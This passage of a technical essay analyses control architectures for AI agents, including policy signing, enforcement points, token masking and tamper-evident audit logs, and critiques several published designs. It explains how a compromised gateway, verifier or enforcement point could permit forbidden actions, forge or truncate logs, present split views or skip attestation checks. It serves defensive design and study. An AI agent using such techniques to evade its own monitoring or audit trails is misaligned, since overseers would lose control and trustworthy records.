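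Signed authorisations therefore make the decision point the component that the shop most needs to protect. This is an improvement only if the decision point is harder to attack than the gateway. It can be smaller than the gateway, and it doesn't need the payment credential or a connection to the open internet. But it has to read requests from a gateway that may be compromised, so an attacker who controls the gateway could use a flaw in the code that reads them to take over the decision point too.

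The payment system can limit the damage with fixed rules of its own. It could refuse to refund more than the customer paid, or to send money to any account other than the one that made the purchase. These rules are cruder than the full policy, but an attacker with a stolen decision key could not override them without also compromising the payment system.

Another option is to require several decision nodes to approve each request. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for health data, in which the gateways only forward requests. Each decision node evaluates the policy, and the party holding the data releases it only on receiving a certificate for that request, which requires permits from a majority of the nodes. In tests, false permits from a minority of compromised nodes never led to a release, but the paper claims no protection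 once an attacker controls a majority. It also assumes that the component that counts the permits is trustworthy. An attacker who controlled it could issue certificates without any permits.

The payment system is the last check, and nothing in this arrangement protects against an attacker who controls it. Such an attacker wouldn't need an authorisation. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, lists among its threats a dishonest verifier, which can grant unauthorised access by skipping the signature check or ignoring the policy.

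### If the authoring point or the verifier is compromised

Suppose the attacker steals the finance department's signing key instead of compromising the gateway. The attacker raises the refund cap from 200 to 50,000 euros and signs the new policy, which every gateway accepts. The decision point correctly permits a 5,000-euro refund, the payment system pays it, and the log records it accurately. An audit verifier that compares the log with the policy and the payment system finds no discrepancies.

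In some ways, this is worse than a compromised gateway, because it affects every enforcement point that uses the policy and produces records that make the theft look compliant. Sharma describes a related case, in which a harmful action that fits the policy is recorded as compliant. The usual reconciliation can't catch either, because it checks whether the system followed the policy, not whether the policy was right. The verifier would have to compare the policy with something the attacker didn't write, such as the minutes of the meeting where the finance department set the cap. A sudden rise in total daily refunds might also alert someone.

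Requiring several signatures makes the theft harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes signed records for human decisions about halted agents, but acknowledges that anyone holding a valid key can sign a malicious decision that passes verification. A stronger version of the scheme requires signatures from a set number of registered people and counts each person only once. If the shop required two of three finance managers to sign, one stolen key would no longer be enough, though keeping two of the keys on the same laptop would remove most of that protection.

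A compromised audit verifier is less dangerous by itself. The attacker can learn customers' details and hide violations by reporting that everything is in order, but can't pay a refund or change the cap. The attacker can enable violations only if the shop has also given the verifier the power to act, for example by letting it restart a gateway that an alarm had stopped.

The shop can also repeat an audit if the original records survive outside the compromised verifier. A second auditor can check last month's refunds and find what the first missed. The shop may never get the money back, but it can stop further losses. The attacker therefore gains most by compromising both the gateway, to pay the refund, and the verifier, to keep anyone from noticing.

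### When one cause opens both boundaries

The chance of such a combined attack depends partly on how often the two fall together. Consider the arrangement with authoring and audit outside, where a compromised gateway can pay a forbidden refund and only the verifier would reveal it. Let c be the chance, over a year, that a single cause gives an attacker both the gateway and the verifier. Let pE and pV be the chances that an attacker compromises the enforcement point and the verifier separately, without such a cause. The chance of an unnoticed violation is then

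P = c + (1 − c) × pE × pV

The first term covers the years in which the shared cause occurs and compromises both boundaries at once. In the remaining years, the attacker needs two separate break-ins, and if these are independent, the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities.

Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that pE = pV = 5%. If no shared cause can compromise both boundaries, P is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If the gateway and verifier were in a single boundary, one break-in would compromise both, so P would be 5%. Separation therefore reduces the risk twentyfold. With a shared cause at c = 1%, P rises to about 1.25%, so separation reduces the risk only fourfold, and the shared cause accounts for about 80% of the remaining risk.

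The formula applies only to violations that nobody notices. The chance of the forbidden refund is no lower, because in this arrangement the refund requires only a compromised gateway.

It also assumes that the separate break-ins are independent, which is optimistic. An attacker who controls the gateway may have a better chance of compromising the verifier, for instance by sending it a log entry that exploits a flaw in its software. If half of such attempts succeeded, P would be 2.5% even with c = 0. The useful value for pV is therefore the probability that the verifier is compromised given that the gateway already is.

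When the gateway and the log server are compromised together, the cause is often an ordinary administrative arrangement, such as using one administrator account or cloud account for both. A shared build pipeline, the system that turns source code into installed software, is another cause, because a single malicious change would reach both machines in the next update.

Naming separate roles does not rule this out. In AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, different roles verify the checkout, the payment authorisation and the limits on the payment credential, but *ActWithin* (2026) notes that one entity may combine them. Silverlock recommends two enforcement points that fail independently where possible, one in the software that runs the agent's tools and one in the network. Both still depend on the same policy and stored state, so Silverlock requires this shared part to fail closed.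 That helps if the shared part fails, but not if an attacker controls it and sends both enforcement points the same false state.

In the illustrative figures, starting from c = 1%, halving the chance of a separate break-in at the verifier lowers P only from 1.25% to about 1.12%, while halving c lowers it to about 0.75%. The shop would therefore probably gain more from giving the verifier its own administrator and cloud account than from hardening a verifier that the gateway's administrator can replace.

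## Published designs for AI agents and where they place the boundaries

Several published designs for controlling AI agents assign policy, enforcement and audit to separate components, but separate components can still share a trust boundary. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) write in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* that the separation between the ten parts of their design is logical, and that it becomes an enforceable security boundary only where the parts also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains (groups of components that a single fault can take down together).

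Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV) specifies which side of a trust boundary policy authoring, enforcement and audit each belong on. Sharma, an identity and access specialist, describes the design in a single-author preprint and makes a strong claim about what happens when enforcement is breached.

### How EHV blocks an action

EHV is meant for hospitals and other regulated organisations, where a rule can change faster than staff can put it into practice. In Sharma's hypothetical example, the US drug regulator cuts the dose of vincristine, a cancer drug for children, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. A hospital network then has to give the new limit to all 5,000 of its AI agents that recommend doses.

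The policy authors use their own systems to write and sign the limit. They keep the signing keys in a key management service or in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign data without releasing the key. The signed policy then goes to the machines where the agents run.

On each of these machines, one program acts as both decision point and enforcement point. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The program checks the policy's signature, merges the update with the policy it already has, and turns the result into a lookup table that lists what may come next at each point in an agent's output.

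A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To pick each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Between these two steps, EHV looks up which tokens the policy allows next and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of exactly zero. Under the new limit, the model can't write a dose of 1.5, regardless of its training or any malicious prompt. EHV would keep the shop's agent from writing a forbidden refund request, whereas the gateway blocks the request afterwards.

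The program also signs a record of each action, including the policy version and outcome, and sends it to audit verifiers outside the protected area. EHV therefore places authoring and audit outside that area and keeps decision and enforcement together.

### What a breach would do

According to Sharma, a breach of the enforcement point "results in fail-closed behavior (no actions permitted)". Sharma adds that the breach can't lead to forged policies or suppressed audit records, because the policy-signing keys and the verification software are outside the enforcement point. The claim about forged policies is sound, since other machines would reject a policy without a valid signature.

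The claim about failing closed does not follow. Suppose the new vincristine limit arrives with a valid signature, but an attacker already controls the program that checks signatures. The attacker can make the program ignore the update, keep the old lookup table or stop masking tokens altogether. Nothing outside the protected area has to approve the individual dose, so a recommendation of 1.5 goes through.

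EHV has an automatic halt. The program must regularly obtain a fresh attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running in the protected area, and it denies every action if the last one is too old. But the same program checks the age and issues the denial, so an attacker who controls it can skip both. Attestation could expose an attacker who replaced the program, but it may miss one who takes over the genuine program while it is running, because this kind of attestation typically measures the software as it was loaded. Sharma names a processor vulnerability, StackWarp, as one possible way for an attacker to get in.

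Another part of EHV could make the claim partly true. Agents use short-lived credentials, each valid for one class of actions during one attestation period, which Sharma sets at 60 seconds for healthcare. If an outside service stopped issuing credentials to a suspect machine, and the hospital's systems refused requests without a valid one, the attacker would lose access within about a minute. But someone would first have to notice the breach. Until then, a "dosage" credential would allow a dangerous dose as well as a safe one.

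The audit claim has a similar problem, because the compromised program also signs the records. It can sign and send a record of a 0.75 dose when the agent recommended 1.5, or send no record at all. The false record would pass outside systems' checks of the signature and the dose, although Sharma argues that their independent verification preserves audit integrity. Exposing the false record would require comparing it with another source, such as the pharmacy's own list of what it dispensed.

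Sharma suggests isolating policy merging from token masking in future versions, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the other. This would give an attacker less code to exploit, but one who reached the masking component could still switch the masking off.

### Where the masking takes place

Sharma gives two locations for the masking. In the architecture diagram and the appendix, it happens in the protected memory of the main processor, while the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) that the diagram labels as untrusted. In the discussion of threats, the masking runs on the GPU. In this version, the protected program works out the permitted tokens in advance and pushes the list to what Sharma calls a secure buffer in GPU memory.

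The two versions protect against different attackers. If the protected program both masks the scores and picks the token, an attacker who controls the GPU can distort the scores, but can only steer the model from one permitted action to another. If the GPU does the masking, the same attacker can ignore the list and pick any token without altering the protected program or invalidating its attestation.

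Sharma's estimate that masking adds about 0.033 milliseconds per token comes from the passage about the GPU, so it applies to a different version of the design from the one with stronger protection. Sharma lists NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with a protected mode, among the hardware EHV could use. Using it might reconcile the two versions if attestation also covered the GPU.

### What the model checker examined

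The main evidence for EHV is a formal check of its logic. Sharma described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying which states a system can be in and how it can move between them. The program TLC then searched every state this description allows for one in which a forbidden action had a status other than "deny".

The description has five variables: the current policy, the action under evaluation, whether the network is connected, the enforcement status (permit, deny or escalate to a person) and the position in the lookup table. Sharma limited it to five policy versions and three actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case that needs a person's decision). TLC searched to a depth of 8, generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, and found no violations.

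A check like this can reveal design mistakes, such as a policy update that arrives halfway through an action and lets an unsafe dose through. Small models are often enough to expose them. Sharma acknowledges that this model leaves out several agents acting at once and realistic conflicts between policy updates.

It also leaves out a compromised enforcement point. None of the five variables represents one, and Sharma's stated assumptions include uncompromised hardware. The result therefore does not support the claim that a breach stops all actions. Modelling a breach would take one extra step, in which the enforcement point sets the status to "permit" regardless of the action. TLC would then find a violation of the safety property almost immediately. To restore the property, Sharma would have to add a component outside the enforcement point that could refuse the action.

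There are also no measurements of EHV's speed on real hardware. Sharma describes enforcement in less than one millisecond as a target and proposes testing it with five workloads. These include an unsafe dose and a long network outage, but none involves a compromised enforcement point.

### Who holds the keys in other designs

Mandato, Five-Plane, OpenAgentFlow and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model address the same problem but keep the keys in different places. They deal mainly with an attacker who manipulates the agent, and much less with one who controls the software that checks it.

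In Mandato, the person or organisation the agent acts for signs a "mandate" that lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each, and whether a call needs human confirmation. An agent can delegate part of its mandate to another agent, but never more than it has. A proxy intercepts each call, and a separate decision service checks it against the mandate. The decision service is deterministic, like Goujon's policy engine.

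The proxy holds the only identity that the tool servers accept, and the servers never receive the mandate. Racioppi, of the Italian company Hyperlabs, is the only author. Mandato is still under construction and has no published measurements.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) spreads enforcement more widely. One "reasoning plane" makes every decision, and four other planes carry it out. For a refund, the network plane would open a connection to the payment system, the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential with only the rights needed, the endpoint plane would check the machine the agent runs on, and the data plane would limit which customer records the agent could read.

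Everyone who delegates authority to an agent signs that delegation. The reasoning plane signs the decision records, and each enforcing plane signs a report of what it did. Tallam is also a sole author and works for the company Kamiwaza. The published tests cover only the decision software, with simulated agents and enforcing planes.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves policies, session history and audit records out of the agents and into a shared "control plane". A single enforcement point checks all the agents' actions, including screen taps and tool calls, before they take effect. This separates the agents from the controls, but the description of the architecture mentions no signing keys for policies or records. If it has none, write access to the control plane would be enough to change a rule.

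In the Agent Access Model, an identity broker issues a separate credential for each task, and the credential expires no later than the task does. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, holds a second key that proves its right to use the credential. Someone who steals only the credential can't use it, and the language model never receives the key. Silverlock presents the design on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network security services the design calls for. It is a vendor's proposal with no test results, though Silverlock acknowledges several of its gaps.

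### Who writes the log

Mandato's proxy writes its own log. Each entry contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change its hash and break the link to the next one. At intervals, an outside service timestamps a summary of recent entries. Racioppi acknowledges that whoever operates the proxy could suppress entries before they are timestamped, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

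Racioppi also argues that an outside auditor could verify that the log is complete, because every call passes through the proxy. This is true only if the proxy records every call. The evaluation plan includes a better check, which compares the calls the tool servers observed with the log entries while testers restart the proxy or interrupt the decision service. Racioppi plans this as a reliability test, but running the same comparison daily would be reconciliation and could expose a compromised proxy.

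Five-Plane's audit records come from more independent sources. The reasoning plane starts a record for each decision, and every enforcing plane adds its own signed report. An auditor who can read only the data plane's reports can still verify what that plane recorded. If an attacker took over the reasoning plane and omitted a refund from its records, the identity plane's report of the credential it had issued might reveal the omission.

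Tallam tested how well the log reveals deletions by deleting one entry at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed deletions of the last entry, because no later entry refers to it. When the system also periodically signed a statement of which entry was the newest, it detected every deletion.

The 88.2% figure doesn't measure how often the chain would catch an attacker, because attackers don't choose at random. An attacker who understood the weakness would delete the newest entry each time, and the chain alone would never reveal the deletion. The trials also don't cover false records, because every entry was accurate when the system wrote it.

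In the Agent Access Model, the broker, the harness, the network controls and other components contribute to one append-only log. For a refund, the harness would record the amount and the network would record a connection to the payment system. The network's record could reveal a connection that the harness had not logged, but it would usually not show the amount, because the network often can't read encrypted traffic. Silverlock leaves protection against tampering to whatever system stores the log.

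OpenAgentFlow's enforcement point supplies the evidence for its own decisions. It also records where sensitive data came from, so it can recognise a phone number from the contacts list when another agent later puts it in an email. It does not accept an agent's statement about the source of data. Chen and colleagues tested this boundary with 20 cases, including forged and missing statements, and the system handled 19 correctly. These tests cover agents that give false information. An attacker who controlled the enforcement point would also control these records.

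### What one breach yields

The table assumes that an attacker controls the enforcement point and nothing outside its boundary. Five-Plane has four enforcing planes, and the table uses the identity plane as the example.

| Design | Keys and powers at the enforcement point | Who writes the log | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHV | Record-signing key; credentials for classes of actions | The protected program | Any action the credentials cover, with false or missing records |
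| Mandato | The identity that tool servers accept | The proxy | Any call those servers allow the proxy to make; false records, and suppression of entries not yet timestamped |
| Five-Plane | Power to issue credentials; key for its own reports | The reasoning plane and all four enforcing planes | Credentials with excessive rights; false reports from one plane |
| OpenAgentFlow | Control over whether actions reach the tools; memory of earlier data | The enforcement point, through the control plane | Any action by the connected agents; false evidence |
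| Agent Access Model | Proof key and credentials of current tasks | The broker, harness, network controls and others | Misuse of current tasks' credentials at approved destinations; false harness records |

In the Agent Access Model, the attacker would still face the network controls, which Silverlock wants to fail independently of the harness. These controls would probably stop the attacker from sending the shop's customer list to an unknown server, but they wouldn't stop a 5,000-euro refund, because the payment system is an approved destination and the network can't usually see the amount. The task credential would limit the damage only if it included a cap that the payment system enforced.

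Most actions in Five-Plane require more than one plane. An attacker who controlled only the network plane could open a connection to the payment system but would have no credential for it. Control of the identity plane would be more dangerous, since that plane issues the credentials. Even a properly issued credential only limits what an agent may do and, unlike the signed, single-use authorisation, doesn't necessarily restrict the payment system to one amount and one account.

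The largest risk in Five-Plane is a compromise of the reasoning plane. Tallam writes that this "would be catastrophic", because the attacker would control every decision, and excludes it from the threats the design is meant to handle. As a safeguard, Tallam proposes making a compromise detectable. The reasoning plane always reaches the same decision from the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun a recorded decision and check whether the result matches.

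This would expose an attacker who recorded a 5,000-euro refund truthfully and marked it as permitted under a 200-euro cap. But the reasoning plane also signs the record of its inputs, so the attacker could enter 140 euros instead and the rerun would match. Tallam recognises this dependence and calls for the audit's integrity to rest on something outside the reasoning plane, but leaves that to whoever deploys the system.

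OpenAgentFlow's control plane is a similarly attractive target. In the researchers' tests, all six basic new rules took effect without anyone changing the agents. This lets an administrator block something quickly, but an attacker with write access to the rules could also use it to permit something everywhere.

OpenAgentFlow also relies on a language model for some decisions, which gives an attacker a way to influence them without breaching anything. Simple rules settle the clear cases, and harder ones go to later stages. In a test on 1,220 recorded agent actions, 502 reached the last stage, where a language model made the decision. The whole system caught 96.59% of the 352 unsafe actions and missed 12. The enforcement point was working as intended during the test, so the result measures how accurately the system judges actions, not how well it would withstand a breach.

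Designers can also limit a breach by splitting up enforcement. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own "sidecar", a program next to it that both decides and enforces. A central control plane writes the policy and sends it to the sidecars but takes no part in individual decisions. An attacker who compromises one sidecar gains control over one agent's actions, whereas Mandato's proxy may serve many agents. The benefit shrinks if all the sidecars run the same software and so share its flaws.

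### The cost in delay and outages

If policy authors work on one side of a boundary and enforcement happens on the other, a new rule takes time to arrive. Sharma gives figures for this. EHV checks its policy against a fresh attestation once per period, and an update that arrives just after a check may wait 59 of the 60 seconds. The 5,000 agents in the example each make 100 recommendations an hour, or 500,000 in total, so the number made under the outdated policy could reach

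500,000 ÷ 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194

Sharma compares this with an organisation that takes 14 days to put a new rule into practice, during which the same agents would make 168 million recommendations. Sharma calls the improvement five orders of magnitude, but the figures give a factor of about 20,500, which is slightly more than four. At the 0.03% violation rate that Sharma uses elsewhere for illustration, only two or three of the 8,194 recommendations would break the new rule. The shop, which makes 1,000 refunds a day, would average less than one in 59 seconds.

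The delay may be shorter in practice, because in another passage Sharma has the program switch to an update it has already received as soon as the current action is complete, without waiting for the next period. An emergency signal for urgent changes is meant to take effect in under a second. Only someone with the authority to sign policy can send it, and each machine accepts at most one every 30 seconds, so that an attacker can't keep the system constantly resetting. An attacker who can block the signal can still keep the delay in place.

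A shorter period would reduce the number of outdated actions but make outages worse. With a period of 10 seconds, the same calculation gives 1,250 recommendations instead of 8,194. But EHV denies every action once its last attestation is older than one period, so a network fault lasting just over 10 seconds could stop all the agents, whereas with a 60-second period they might keep running.

An attacker can cause such a halt without breaking into anything. Sharma mentions jamming the network or tampering with the address lookup that machines use to find the attestation service. Every agent in the affected area would stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted. Sharma considers this preferable to acting on an outdated policy and recommends several independent routes to the attestation service. That is a reasonable choice for refunds, but in a hospital, an agent could cause harm if it stopped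 monitoring patients.

The other designs make the same trade-off in different places. Racioppi's proxy refuses calls if its list of withdrawn mandates is older than a set limit, so an attacker who blocks updates to the list can also stop the agents. In Silverlock's model, changes to a task's permissions apply only to future tasks. A task already running with a ten-minute limit could keep its old permissions until it ended, which would be enough time for about seven refunds in the shop.

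In Silverlock's model, an agent that asks to read sensitive data first loses some of its permissions, such as permission to send messages outside the company. The harness holds back the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. This prevents the agent from leaking the data before the restrictions apply, but a single unresponsive enforcement point can block every task that depends on it.

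The decisions take little time. In Tallam's tests, the decision software needed about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% of the rule checks in OpenAgentFlow took less than half a millisecond. Tallam's figures exclude the time spent waiting for the enforcing planes, which may be much longer. The identity plane typically needs tens of milliseconds, and a detailed check of data permissions could take seconds.

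Tallam therefore lets organisations decide which planes must finish before an action goes ahead. For less sensitive actions, a slower plane can finish afterwards, and the system tries to undo the action if that plane reports a failure. Undoing the action may work for a draft document, but a shop that has already paid a refund would have to get the money back from the customer.

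## What can be proved about audit records after a compromise

Several of these designs link their log entries with hashes, but Tallam's deletion test showed that a hash chain alone does not reveal the removal of its newest entry. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have studied how to protect a log after a break-in, and they have identified exactly which entries an attacker can still change.

Suppose the shop's gateway numbers its log entries and once an hour sends the audit verifier a checkpoint, a short value calculated from every entry so far. The last checkpoint covers entries up to 1,000, and an attacker takes control of the gateway just after it writes entry 1,040. The shop handles about 42 refunds an hour, so the 40 entries since the checkpoint represent nearly an hour of refunds.

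### Hash chains

With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two inputs that give the same value. If the gateway chains its log entries as Mandato's proxy does, it calculates the value for each new entry like this:

value 1,001 = hash(value 1,000, contents of entry 1,001)

The checkpoint is value 1,000. If the attacker changes the amount in entry 990, every value from 990 onwards changes, and value 1,000 no longer matches the verifier's copy.

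*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots that run on language models, expresses this as a game. The attacker receives the complete log and may alter, delete, insert, reorder or cut off records. The attacker wins if the altered log still matches a final value that the system signed or stored elsewhere beforehand. The chance of winning is negligible if the hash function is sound and the software encodes records unambiguously. Unambiguous encoding matters because if a program joined order numbers and amounts without a separator, order 12 for 345 euros and order 123 for 45 euros would both become "12345" and have the same hash.

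A checkpoint can be used to detect damage to the log, but not to repair it. The attacker can still delete all 1,000 entries from the gateway, and the verifier can then detect only that they are missing. AU-9(2) therefore calls for a copy on another machine.

The chain doesn't protect the 40 newer entries. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so the attacker can rewrite entries 1,001 to 1,040, recalculate their values and send the verifier a new checkpoint that follows correctly from value 1,000. Signing each entry with a fixed key on the gateway wouldn't help, because the attacker now has that key.

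*AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harm caused by groups of agents, excludes this gap from its proof. The theorem assumes that a published commitment (a kind of checkpoint) already covers every message before the attack. Deleting a message before a commitment covers it counts as a compromise of the live recorder, which only shorter intervals and duplicate recorders limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain. This puts checkpoints beyond the gateway's control, but entries written since the last anchor are as exposed as the shop's 40. With a checkpoint every minute, the shop would have fewer than one exposed entry on average.

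### Keys that change after every entry

In 1997, the cryptographers Bellare and Yee proposed a way to protect those 40 entries. It provides what they called forward integrity, which means that an attacker who breaks into a machine and takes its current key still can't alter earlier records without detection. A year later, Schneier and Kelsey described a full protocol in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

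The gateway and the verifier begin with a shared secret key. The gateway uses it to calculate a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can produce. For entry 1,040, the gateway then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain, which gives value 1,040.
2. It calculates a tag for that value with key 1,040.
3. It hashes key 1,040 to obtain key 1,041.
4. It erases key 1,040.

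The attacker therefore finds only key 1,041. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to recover key 1,040, so the attacker can't produce a valid tag for an altered version of any of the 40 entries. The verifier kept the first key and can calculate all the others by hashing it repeatedly.

The protection depends on the gateway really erasing its old keys. If the shop's cloud provider had taken a snapshot of the gateway's memory at entry 600, an attacker with access to the snapshot could calculate every later key and forge all 40 entries. Changing the key less often also weakens the protection. If the gateway changed it after every ten entries, an attacker might hold the key for up to the last nine entries.

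The verifier also has to check every tag. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes an attack that works when auditors check only the newest one. The attacker changes entries 1,001 to 1,040, recalculates the chain and leaves the old tags as they are. The attacker then writes entry 1,041 with a valid tag, since key 1,041 is available. An auditor without the keys sends the latest chain value and tag to the trusted server, which confirms that they match. The server detects the forgery only if it checks each old tag against its entry.

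Sharing a secret key also weakens separation of duties, because the verifier can calculate every key the gateway has ever used. An attacker who controls the verifier can therefore forge the gateway's entries. Ma and Tsudik avoid this in one of their schemes by using signatures, which anyone can check with a public key. On a laptop of the time, the fastest version took about 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries, which would be ten days of refunds for the shop.

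Schneier and Kelsey consider their scheme unnecessary when the gateway has a fast and reliable connection to the verifier, because the gateway can send each entry as soon as it writes it. The shop's gateway is normally online, so evolving keys would matter mainly during an interruption, which an attacker could cause before breaking in. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines that reach the verifier only occasionally record one another's chain values. If the shop's French gateway had recorded the German gateway's value at entry 1,035, an attacker on the German gateway couldn't change that entry or any earlier one without contradicting the French log.

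From entry 1,041 onwards, the attacker can write anything and give it a valid tag. The auditor also doesn't know that the break-in happened after entry 1,040. Schneier and Kelsey note that a careful attacker might record a phony attack hours after the real one. Signs of an intrusion at entry 1,200 therefore don't show that entries 1,041 to 1,199 are genuine.

### When the end of the log is missing

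An attacker who can't forge the 40 entries may still want to delete some. The last few are the most likely to contain traces of the break-in, such as a series of malformed requests. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and they found that earlier schemes, including Schneier and Kelsey's, didn't prevent it. If the attacker deletes entries 1,031 to 1,040, the log ends at entry 1,030, and its chain is still correct and its tags still valid. The verifier's checkpoint covers only entry 1,000, so the verifier has no reason to expect ten more entries.

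After the deletion, the attacker cannot add valid entries to the log, because the next one would have to be number 1,031 and the gateway has erased key 1,031. The attacker can therefore either leave the old entries in place and continue the log, or remove some and add nothing more. A long gap in the log would be noticeable at noon but perhaps not at four in the morning.

Heartbeats let the verifier notice at any hour that the log has stopped. The gateway writes an entry every minute, even if nothing has happened, and authenticates it like any other. After the cut, the attacker can't produce the heartbeat that should follow entry 1,030, so the verifier sees that it is missing. Ma and Tsudik considered logging at a fixed rate wasteful because real events come irregularly. That is a fair objection for a small sensor or a medical implant, but the shop would add only 1,440 short entries a day.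 A bigger problem is that a crash also stops the heartbeats, so the attacker can crash the gateway to give the missing entries an innocent explanation.

Ma and Tsudik's own solution replaces the separate tags with a single tag for the whole log:

new total tag = hash(old total tag, tag for the new entry)

The gateway erases the old total and the individual tag after each step. After the break-in, the attacker has the total for 1,040 entries but can't work backwards to the total for 1,030, so a log cut to 1,030 entries fails verification. After an ordinary crash, the complete log still passes. The verifier can distinguish a shortened log from an ordinary crash, provided the tag survives. The gateway must not keep old totals in a backup, because an attacker who finds the total for entry 1,030 can restore it.

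A failed check shows that something is wrong in the log, but it doesn't identify or recover the missing entries. Ma and Tsudik also require signed opening and closing entries, so that an attacker can't delete the whole log and claim it never existed, or stop it early and present it as complete.

In the table, the checkpoint protects entries 1 to 1,000 in every row, and the verifier checks all tags.

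| Method | Rewrite entries 1,001–1,040 | Cut off some of those entries unnoticed | Write false entries from 1,041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolving keys | No | Yes | Yes, if nothing has been cut |
| Evolving keys and heartbeats | No | Only if a crash seems plausible | Yes, if nothing has been cut |
| Evolving keys and one total tag | No | No | Yes, if nothing has been cut |

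### Tree-structured logs

To check one old entry in a hash chain, a verifier has to process all the entries between it and a checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaced the chain with a tree. The logging system hashes each entry, hashes those values in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one value, the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint.

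To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the logging system supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with entry 3 and checks whether the result equals the root. This proof needs three hashes, and a proof for the shop's 1,040 entries would need at most 11. For a log of 80 million events, the proof was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

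A similar proof shows that the system has only added to the log. Suppose the verifier holds one root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The logging system supplies five hashes, covering entries 1–2, 3, 4, 5–6 and 7. The verifier recalculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, the first three entries haven't changed.

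This means frequent checking takes few resources. Crosby and Wallach argue that such checking is essential, because a log operator who knows that nobody will audit a new entry can tamper with it without risk. Schneier and Kelsey trust the logging machine until an attacker seizes it, but Crosby and Wallach never trust it. In their design, whoever submits an event receives a signed root and immediately passes it on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

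In the shop, the decision point could submit its decisions to the log this way. If it had forwarded the root for entry 1,040 before the break-in, the attacker couldn't have rewritten any of the 40 entries. But if the gateway is the only machine that both submits events and holds roots, the tree protects no more than the hourly checkpoint does.

### Witnesses against a double history

An attacker who controls a log can keep two versions of it and show them to different readers, which engineers call a split view. The shop's finance department might see a log with a 5,000-euro refund marked as approved, while the outside auditor sees one without that refund. Each version has a correct tree and a valid signature, so neither reader notices the difference unless they compare roots.

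Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site, have the same problem. If a certificate authority makes a mistake, or attackers take it over, as happened at DigiNotar in 2011, it can issue a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public, tree-structured logs of certificates, so that anyone can look for suspicious certificates and audit the logs. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that don't appear in a log.

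That refusal makes an unlogged certificate useless, which addresses the problem of missing entries in ordinary audit logs. The shop could do the same by having the payment system issue a refund only after it receives proof that the decision is in the log. An attacker on the gateway then couldn't get a refund without leaving a record, but refunds would stop whenever the log was unavailable.

A proof that a record is in the log is stronger evidence than a promise to add it. Certificate logs normally return a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. Filippo Valsorda explains that clients of newer transparency logs check inclusion proofs instead, and that these logs protect better against split views. If the shop accepted a promise, it would pay the refund before anyone could know whether the log contained the record.

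Witnesses guard against split views. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying a proof that the log has grown consistently from earlier ones. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

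If the shop has three witnesses and readers require two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view to succeed. Honest witnesses won't sign both histories, but the dishonest one can sign each alongside a different honest witness. With four witnesses and three required signatures, any two groups of signers share at least two witnesses, so one dishonest witness isn't enough. Readers also need to rely on the same set of witnesses, because an attacker could otherwise show each set its own history.

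Witnesses don't have to see the shop's customer data. In the IETF's *CLL* (2026), an individual draft for logs that an organisation keeps locally, an entry is typically just the hash of a signed record, and outside witnesses receive only checkpoints. They can confirm that nobody has rewritten the log, but they can't judge its contents. If the attacker logs a 5,000-euro refund as 140 euros, every witness will still sign the next checkpoint.

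The IETF draft *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes logs of the encryption keys used in messaging. Users can check a log's content because they look up the keys attached to their own accounts and can recognise one that they didn't create. An operator that hides entries from some users creates a permanent fork that is easy to detect. The shop's customers might likewise notice if a refund recorded against their order never arrived, but they wouldn't notice a refund that the attacker paid to themselves without a genuine order.

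### Records that nobody wrote

All of these methods start from an existing entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that a verifier can't establish from a log alone that it is complete, even if the log is unaltered. Suppose the gateway either paid no forbidden refund or paid one without recording it. The signed entries and the checkpoint are identical in both cases, so a verifier who has only those can't tell which happened, however strong the cryptography.

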